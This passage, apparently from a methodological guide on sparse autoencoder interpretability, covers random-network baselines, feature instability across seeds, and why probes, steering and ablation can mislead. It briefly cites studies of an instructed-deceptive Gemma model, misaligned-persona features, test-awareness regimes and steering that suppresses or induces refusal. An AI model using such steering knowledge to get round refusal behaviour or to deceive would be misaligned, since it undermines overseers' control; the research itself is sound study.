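A list of separating features depends on the model, the prompts and the SAE. A researcher can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights to see how much of the list depends on what the model has learned, and with a second SAE trained on the same model to see how much depends on the SAE. Shuffling the condition labels tests neither dependence, because it leaves the model and the SAE unchanged.

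### A network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an older language model, with random weights. At each layer they averaged the activations over tokens and looked for principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives the word "terrible" much the same vector each time, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains.

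They propose a remedy that works like a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained model and on many copies with fresh random weights, then calculates the p-value from how many copies score at least as well as the trained model. With 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none significantly beat the random copies. When the task was parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat them. In Pythia-160M, a small base model, they kept the trained token embeddings, randomised everything after them, and predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers beat the random ones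 by about 25 standard deviations.

Individual words reveal so much about a review's sentiment that a trained model has little room to do better than a random one, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Refusal studies have the same problem. If "explosives" appears in 60 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones, a feature that fires only on that word would have an AUROC of about 0.79, and an SAE trained on a random network could easily contain such a feature. Comparing trained and random networks is more informative with matched prompts, where few features from a random network should separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

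Which parts to randomise depends on the explanation the researcher wants to exclude:

| What the researcher changes | Explanation that the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Condition labels | Sampling noise |
| All of the model's weights | Differences in wording that any network of this design would pass on |
| The layers, but not the token embeddings | Information already in the learned word vectors |
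| The orientation of the activations, with the SAE fixed | Separation by any set of directions arranged like the SAE's |
| Instruction tuning, by using the base model | Differences that the model learned before tuning |

The first and fourth take little compute because neither requires training a new SAE. For the fourth, the researcher applies one random rotation to all the activations before encoding them. The rotation should be around the average activation, so that the average stays where it is, because the encoder's bias is fitted to it. If the rotated activations yield as many separating features as the real ones, the conditions may still differ, but the SAE's particular directions contribute little to finding the difference.

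### Readable features from random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether clear descriptions show that features are more than noise. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. A language model then described 100 features per SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

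The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell close to chance, so the scoring method does give low scores to features with no pattern.

A random network could keep enough of its input's structure for an SAE to find. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse code $z$ intact, so an SAE can still recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also add to it.

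The features from trained and random networks did differ in complexity. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those from random networks usually fired on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average description score can't establish that an SAE has captured something the model learned in training. A researcher with a feature labelled "dangerous weapons" should list the tokens it fires on. If the list is mostly "bomb" and "explosives", the feature could have come from a random network.

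### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead keep the trained model and randomise parts of the SAE. The November 2026 version of their paper first tests SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions that switch on independently, so they could check whether each SAE found those directions. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

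There is no list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so a random projection determines when each feature fires. The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these on the base models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

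The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. The fuller results for the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma are less even:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
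|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. Across all settings, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining gaps may also be real, since each comparison used only three training seeds, which is few for detecting a difference. The frozen encoder also fell well behind on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, when guessing would score 0.5.

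The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it's also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a component of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given target, while training could bring any soft-frozen direction to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary concept exactly, but partial alignment may be enough for good scores. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a component of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-feature probing score to 0.64.

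The editing score has a high floor in some settings. It averages how well swapping feature values changes one fact about Paris, such as its country, and how well it leaves others, such as its language, unchanged. An edit that does nothing succeeds completely on the second part, so it scores about 0.5. One frozen baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. We can therefore learn little about either SAE from how close these scores are.

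The probing result matters most for comparing conditions, because the test picks features by their mean difference between two sets of texts, as many condition studies do. Even with a frozen encoder, the best feature classified texts with 64% accuracy, because among tens of thousands of random projections, some correlate with almost any difference. Such a feature can still separate the conditions on new prompts, so testing on held-out data won't rule it out. The difference it detects is real, but the researcher can't conclude that the model computes with that feature or that the feature's label describes the difference.

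Korznikov and colleagues now describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", although the abstract still concludes that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The evidence supports the narrower claim about evaluation. For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data and looking at the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on a single GPU, so a study that trains its own SAEs can usually train the baselines too.

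### A second autoencoder for the same model

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different seed can lead to different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a base model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if at least one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the feature's own.

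On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it does so in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
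| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Training for longer helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Unstable features fired less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing unstable features hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

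A researcher who finds ten separating features in one such SAE should therefore expect two or three to be missing from another, if the ten are typical. The second SAE may still capture the same information, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ.

Suppose, for example, that two SAEs each cover a plane with three directions, the first at 0°, 120° and 240° and the second at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane from at most two active features. But the closest directions across the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match. If the conditions differ by a vector of length 1 at 0°, one feature rises by 1 in the first SAE, while two features rise by 1 each in the second. A researcher studying refusal would therefore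 report one feature with the first SAE and two with the second, even though the activations are identical.

If $\delta_i$ is the mean difference in feature $i$, both researchers get the same vector when they compute the reconstructed difference, $\sum_i \delta_i d_i$. So a comparison between SAEs should include the cosine between these sums as well as the overlap between the feature lists. If the sums agree but the lists don't, the shift in the model's state is better established than any breakdown of it into features.

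Similarity scores between SAEs also have to be compared with the score expected by chance. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14 on average, so a score of 0.14 is no evidence of agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, compares every stability score with what random dictionaries would produce. With limited training on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoders' directions more similar, but agreement in when features fired and what they did lagged behind. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a second SAE would find the same features.

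Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the two checks by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although automated descriptions could still score highly. The failure was therefore visible in the stability measure but not in the description scores. But stability can't show that a feature represents a regime, since a feature for the word "bomb" could reappear in every SAE.

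### Larger dictionaries and different training data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic account of why SAEs differ. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few basic features, or atoms, drawn from a fixed set. If the inputs combine these atoms in enough ways, any other dictionary that describes the representations exactly with fewer directions than there are atoms must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for a single input.

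An SAE usually has too few features to hold all the atoms. The theory predicts that it will learn the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, then a nearly optimal SAE with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

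for some constant $C$. The proof assumes that no atom always appears together with another, and that the SAE allows the right number of active features.

To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%, so similarity between the collections can't explain all of the agreement.

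The theory also predicts that broad features lost to feature splitting will return in larger SAEs. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAE grew, then easier again. It no longer became harder to find when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may cause much of the splitting.

These results are evidence against treating every SAE's features as arbitrary, but two SAEs can still produce quite different lists. At 26% to 59% overlap, a researcher who replaced an SAE trained on web text with one trained on chats might keep only three to six of ten typical features. Common features were also the most likely to persist, so features for regimes such as suspicion of being tested, which may be rare in ordinary training text, may be less likely to. The percentages also may not apply to a chat model about to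 answer, because its activations differ from an embedding of a finished text.

### Drift from retraining alone

The second check is especially important for a study that trains a new SAE after each stage of fine-tuning, because features can move when either the model or the SAE changes. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, isolates the effect of retraining the SAE. At each real step, training starts from the previous SAE and continues on activations from the newly fine-tuned model. The control trains the same way on activations from the original model, which doesn't change, so any movement comes from retraining.

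For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the release reports a share of 95.1%, which appears to be the control's drift as a percentage of the drift in the real chain. The share is 91.3% after adjusting for features that never fire. If the 95.1% does mean this, features that moved by 0.100 during fine-tuning would have moved by about 0.095 without it. The study repeated the SAE training with several seeds but not the fine-tuning, so another fine-tuning run could give a different share.

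Chopra used one fixed SAE throughout, which avoided differences caused by retraining, though the SAE's thresholds can still exaggerate small changes. Researchers who train separate SAEs for a base model and its chat version can check for such differences by training two SAEs on the base model. If those two differ as much as the base and chat SAEs do, the comparison provides no evidence that tuning changed the features.

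### Would individual neurons avoid the problem?

Two groups argued in late 2026 that researchers can often study a model's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLP layers, instead of a learned dictionary. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports work at the company Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A language model given written descriptions of the neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

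That accuracy comes from telling true cases from random text, which is easier than telling them from near misses. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The main advantage of neurons for comparing conditions is that they don't depend on a separate training run with its own random seed. Two researchers with the same model and prompts get the same activations, and neither has to choose a dictionary size or account for reconstruction error. Fine-tuning also leaves each neuron in its place, so a researcher can compare neuron 500 in the base model with neuron 500 in the chat model, although its role may have changed.

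The statistical problems remain with neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Many neurons would separate badly matched prompts, and the same test could find such neurons in a random network. In a mixture-of-experts model such as the Qwen model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units, a neuron may have no activation for many tokens. Two conditions can then differ in which neurons ran as well as in how strongly they fired. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers, so they don't show a difference that attention has written to the residual stream until a later MLP responds to it.

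## Does a separating feature cause the behaviour?

After comparing two sets of prompts, researchers often take the feature that separates them best and add its decoder direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents tools built on SAEs for the Qwen models, describes this practice. But the comparison shows only that the feature and the behaviour occur together. A feature for weapons vocabulary will fire on many requests that a chat model refuses, whether or not it contributes to the refusal.

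### What recorded activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts generally cannot determine what an intervention would do. As an invented example, suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a researcher records two prompts. One has the activation (1, 0) and the output 2, and the other has (3, 0) and 6. The output could be $2x_1$, $2x_1 + 5x_2$ or $2x_1 - 5x_2$, since all three formulas fit both prompts. If the researcher steers by adding (0, 1), the output changes by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which formula is right.

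The records only show how the output varies along the differences between recorded activations. If an intervention moves the activation in any other direction, its effect could have any size and either sign and still be consistent with the records. Mean differences, AUROCs, correlations and probe coefficients are all computed from these records, so none of them can establish whether a separating feature causes the behaviour.

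Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the differences between their activations span at most ten dimensions, while the activations at a single token position have between 768 and 4,096. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside that span. More varied prompts would span more of the space, and with enough of them this result would no longer apply. In a chat model, however, the fixed template tokens before the user's message have the same activations on every prompt, so adding prompts cannot show what steering at those positions would do.

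A researcher with access to the model's weights can also use the gradient as evidence. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if each coordinate of the activation changed slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass, the calculation used in training.

### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

Even with plenty of data, a probe can mispredict an intervention. Let $F(h)$ be an output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $\Delta(h)$ be the change that the intervention makes to the activation $h$. The first-order effect is

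$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right],$$

the average over prompts of the change multiplied by the gradient. The probe fits the output as a straight line in the feature's dot product. Its prediction $\rho$ is the slope of that line times the average change in the dot product. Guo and colleagues show that the gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

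The Stein residual $s$ arises when the output is curved, so the slope fitted across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when other parts of the activation vary with the feature across prompts but the intervention does not change them. The edit-gradient covariance $e$ arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but not necessarily for ablation, which removes a lot on some prompts and nothing on others.

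They give one small example of each part. The actual effects in the table follow from applying the full intervention to their formulas.

| Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | $s = -2$ |
| Two coordinates, always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $c = 1$ |
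| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | $e = -0.5$ |

The two-coordinate example is the most relevant to comparing prompts. The output depends only on $x_2$, but the probe uses $x_1$, which always equals $x_2$. The output therefore appears to rise by 1 whenever $x_1$ does, even though changing $x_1$ alone has no effect. In a refusal study, $x_1$ might be a feature for weapons vocabulary and $x_2$ a representation of harm. Crossed prompts could separate the two only if some of them change one without the other.

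In the last row, the probe predicts the actual effect correctly and the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, and setting an activation to zero may be a large change.

### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models was instruction-tuned, and the eleven tasks were short completions, such as naming a capital city, giving an antonym or adding two numbers. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about refusal or role-play in chat models.

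They chose features with FDFI, which scores how much each feature helps predict the output while allowing for correlations between features. The median first-order effect of steering along these features was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. When they instead selected features by coefficient size and steered by a quarter of a standard deviation, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the features.

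The gradient had the right sign and was closer than the probe in all 380 of these steering tests. This was almost guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the added vector was instead as long as the feature's largest observed contribution, the gradient was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the FDFI features. At five times that length, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

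When ablating a single feature had any effect, gradients predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance because they read only the last token, where many features never fire, and a probe then predicts no change, which counts as an error. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still disagreed in sign with the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases.

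The choice of score also affected which features the researchers found. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by gradients had larger average effects on held-out prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation. The effects were also larger than those for sets chosen by mean difference in 24 of the 28 combinations, but that advantage did not remain significant after correction for the five comparisons, and it was about zero in Gemma 2 2B.

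For example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top-ranked feature moved the activation four times as far. In standardised units of log-probability, the gradient predicted an increase of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd. The actual increases were 0.015 and 0.201.

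Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient-chosen set to do better, so it illustrates the gap but isn't further evidence for it. Gradients can also get the direction of an effect wrong. On a related prompt about Italy, the summed gradients predicted that removing ten features at once would make "Italian" more likely, but it became less likely, both for the FDFI set and for the gradient-chosen set.

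### Steering, ablation and gradient attribution

If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1 for steering, and $f_i$ is its encoder activation, then the two interventions are

$$h' = h + a\,d_i \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - f_i\,d_i \quad \text{(ablation)}.$$

Steering adds the same vector whether or not the feature is active, while ablation removes only the feature's contribution and so does nothing where the feature is inactive. Both formulas edit the model's original activation, which preserves the SAE's reconstruction error. Running the model on an edited reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with the effect of that error.

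| Test | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adding this direction can produce the behaviour | Whether the model does so on its own |
| Ablation | The behaviour on these prompts depends on the feature's contribution | Whether the feature carries the concept in its label |
| Gradient attribution | A small change in the feature would move the chosen output | What a large change would do |

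Gradient attribution needs much less compute than steering or ablation because one backward pass covers every feature. That makes it a good way to choose which features to test with those two methods.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined gradients and ablation on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment with a truthfulness probe from earlier work and, separately, by the gradient of the model's preference for "True". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

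They then removed features that ranked highly on both lists, and the model changed its answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, with no gain in accuracy. The shared features therefore affect how readily the model answers "True", but removing them did not make it more honest.

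### Controls for an intervention

#### A random direction of equal norm

Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so researchers need to test a disturbance of the same size in a random direction for comparison. Tiwari and colleagues matched the number of random features to the number of shared features, but not the size of the disturbance. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing a few at random usually leaves the activation almost unchanged. Their shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's norm on average. Subtracting a random vector of that length, or removing random features that were active on the same prompts, would have been a fairer comparison.

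When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B, they subtracted three feature directions together and compared the result with 50 random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers steered with the feature directions and 6 of 2,400 steered with the random ones. The 72 answers come from at most six prompts, so they are not independent. The random directions still reduced the variety of words by a third.

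#### Several strengths

Testing a feature at a single steering strength can give a misleading picture of what it does. One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's features fires on passages where an AI system says it is only an AI. Without steering, Qwen made such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to zero, the opposite of what the feature's label suggests. At 500, the model dropped the disclaimer and answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

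Comparing features at the same steering strength can also be misleading. *Look Before You Steer* reports that features whose decoder directions have many close neighbours trigger refusal at much lower strengths than isolated ones, probably because steering one of them also moves activations along its neighbours' directions. At a fixed strength, a feature with many neighbours could therefore seem more important to refusal than an isolated one. Plotting the behaviour against strength for each feature avoids this.

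#### General output quality

A steered model may stop refusing because it has stopped writing sensible text. Checks for loops and unusual length are common, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks detected no damage even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was "True" or "False". That suits their task, but a model that always answered "False" would get a perfect coherence score. Researchers should also run the intervention on unrelated tasks, such as recipes or arithmetic, and check the answers for accuracy as well as fluency.

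#### Held-out prompts

Interventions, like comparisons, need to be tested on held-out prompts. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half, ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Their abstract reports a much larger difference, 27% against 6%. Steering strength also needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 90 SAEs on three models, choosing the strength on five instructions and scoring it on five others.

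*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) also tested new wording, using a small SAE trained on GPT-2 small for the same two-name sentence-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. Certain features fired when a particular name was the answer. They still fired strongly after the sentences were reworded, but removing one then lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. A feature can therefore remain a reliable detector on new prompts while losing much of its effect on the output.

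### Features that respond to input and features that move output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* proposes two scores that help explain why good detectors often steer badly. Both use a list of the 20 output tokens that a feature's decoder direction would most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score measures how much the model's probability for the listed tokens rises when the researcher strongly amplifies the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

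The study scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. For example, a layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature that had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

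Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised steering success from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 promoted tokens per text, while random subsets of the same size did not help. This test is partly circular, because both the output score and the measure of success count tokens from the same list. AxBench, which uses a language model as judge, is more independent. Filtering raised the average score there from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

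Those are gains of about 1.9 and 1.2 times. The abstract's "2–3x" relies on the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally reported. The filter also drops concepts whose features score badly, which makes it easier to get a higher average on the rest.

Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. Such a feature could still affect behaviour through later layers without promoting any particular word. The misaligned-persona features that steered chat models came from middle layers. A low output score is therefore a weak reason to discard a candidate feature for a regime.

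Labels are also a poor guide to steering. Across their 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between how well a language model could describe the features and how well the features steered. The correlation fell to about zero once the researchers selected the features that changed the model's predictions most. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* reports results for three features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with labels about JSON, a data format. They produced correctly formatted answers in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases, while adding the word "JSON" to the prompt achieved 67.1%. Two features with labels unrelated to letter case made the model write in lower case more than 91% of the time, compared with 80% when it was prompted to.

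A case study posted online in 2026 suggests that such mismatches may arise because a feature can detect the symbol used to request a behaviour without helping to produce it. The experimenter fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model on prompts containing numerical personality scores, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some features tracked the number with correlations of around 0.9, but steering them had little reliable effect. Steering along the difference in means between anxious and calm prompts did change the model's personality. The number features were hardly aligned with that direction (median rank 7,695), while features that separated anxious from calm text were much more closely aligned with it (median rank 70).

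Two details weaken this comparison. The steering direction and the higher-ranking features both came from contrasts between anxious and calm text, so they were likely to align somewhat anyway. And in a test on 90 answers, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism the model expressed (−0.015), so a feature that detects the number was unlikely to drive the behaviour. For refusal, the features that detected harmful prompts overlapped considerably with those that made up the steering direction, so detection and steering features are not separate for every behaviour.

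### Why successful steering is not enough

Suppose a feature raises the probability of the word "Sorry". Adding its direction while a chat model reads a request for a soup recipe may well make the model refuse. But on harmful requests, the feature might be inactive and other features might cause the refusal. The experiment would have found one way to cause refusal, but not necessarily the one the model normally uses. The same problem arises in the dispute over reasoning features, since steering a feature that only detects the word "wait" could also lengthen the model's reasoning.

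Large steering strengths make this more likely because they create activations that no prompt would produce. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added vectors of length up to 1,000 to Qwen's residual stream, where activations averaged about 840 in length while the model was writing its answer. The later layers' response to such large additions may be poor evidence of how they process ordinary text.

To show that the model uses the feature without intervention, the researcher must first check whether, and how strongly, the feature fires on the prompts that produce the behaviour. Steering should then work at strengths within the range seen on those prompts, and ablating the feature on the same prompts should reduce the behaviour, as it did in the misaligned-persona work. The researcher can also use patching, which sets the feature on a harmless request to the value it had on a harmful one, and vice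 versa, so that the model itself has produced every value tested. If only steering works, the researcher can report a method of control but not an explanation of why the model normally refuses.

### Why a failed ablation is not enough

Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature has the same effect. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two features and both equal 1 on a harmful request. Removing either feature leaves a sum of 1, so the tendency stays at 1. The gradient is zero for both features because a small change in either keeps the sum above 1, and increasing either by steering has no effect. All three tests miss the features' contribution, but removing both features together reduces the tendency from 1 to 0. Feature splitting makes such cases plausible.

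Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen that they call individually substitutable but jointly necessary. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled the text with placeholder words. They suppressed features by subtracting a fixed vector at every token. The combined vector was 1.9 times as long as each single one, which could explain part of the difference, although random vectors of similar length rarely caused this damage. Unlike ablation, this subtraction continues after a feature's contribution reaches zero, so it is weaker evidence that the model needs the features.

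Munigety removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 small at once, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. Munigety takes this as evidence of redundant pathways, but the ten strongest features each respond to a different name, so most of the fifteen were probably irrelevant to any one prompt. The result shows that the model is usually still accurate without a name's most selective feature. It is unclear how many features for the same name could be removed before accuracy dropped. Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56, but with only ten features the p-value is about 0.09.

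Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 candidate features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A researcher can instead remove all 20 together, compare the effect with removing random sets of 20 active features, and then restore the candidates one at a time to see which bring the behaviour back. If removing the whole group changes nothing, the behaviour may still depend on features the original comparison missed, or on information in the SAE's reconstruction error, which ablation leaves in place.

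## Does a distinct activation profile show that the model is in a distinct regime?

A paper's claim that a model is in a distinct regime may mean only that two sets of prompts produce different activations, or it may mean that the model switches into a state that governs its answers. Several other claims fall between these two, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Separation: the two prompt sets have different activations | Score held-out prompts and compare with shuffled labels |
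| Generalisation: they still differ on new wordings and topics | Fix the direction, then score prompts from other sources against a matched baseline |
| Prediction: the projection predicts behaviour | Check, within one prompt set, whether prompts with higher projections produce the behaviour more often |
| Control: changing the projection changes behaviour | Steer and ablate, with random directions for comparison |
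| Discreteness: the model has a state and not just a position on a scale | Use graded prompts and examine the distribution of projections |

A test of whether a feature predicts refusal has to use either the harmful requests or the harmless ones, because any feature that detects harmful requests will predict refusal when the two sets are combined. A feature that also predicts which harmful requests the model refuses is more closely tied to refusal itself.

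### Why separation is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher looks for a plane that puts one set of activations on one side and the other set on the other. One way is to solve

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i$$

for every prompt $i$, where $y_i$ is 1 in one condition and −1 in the other. In $d$ dimensions there are $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ entries of $w$ and the number $b$. With up to $d + 1$ prompts in general position (no plane contains more than $d$ of them), a solution exists whatever the labels are. In two dimensions, for example, a line can split three points in any way, provided that they don't lie on one line.

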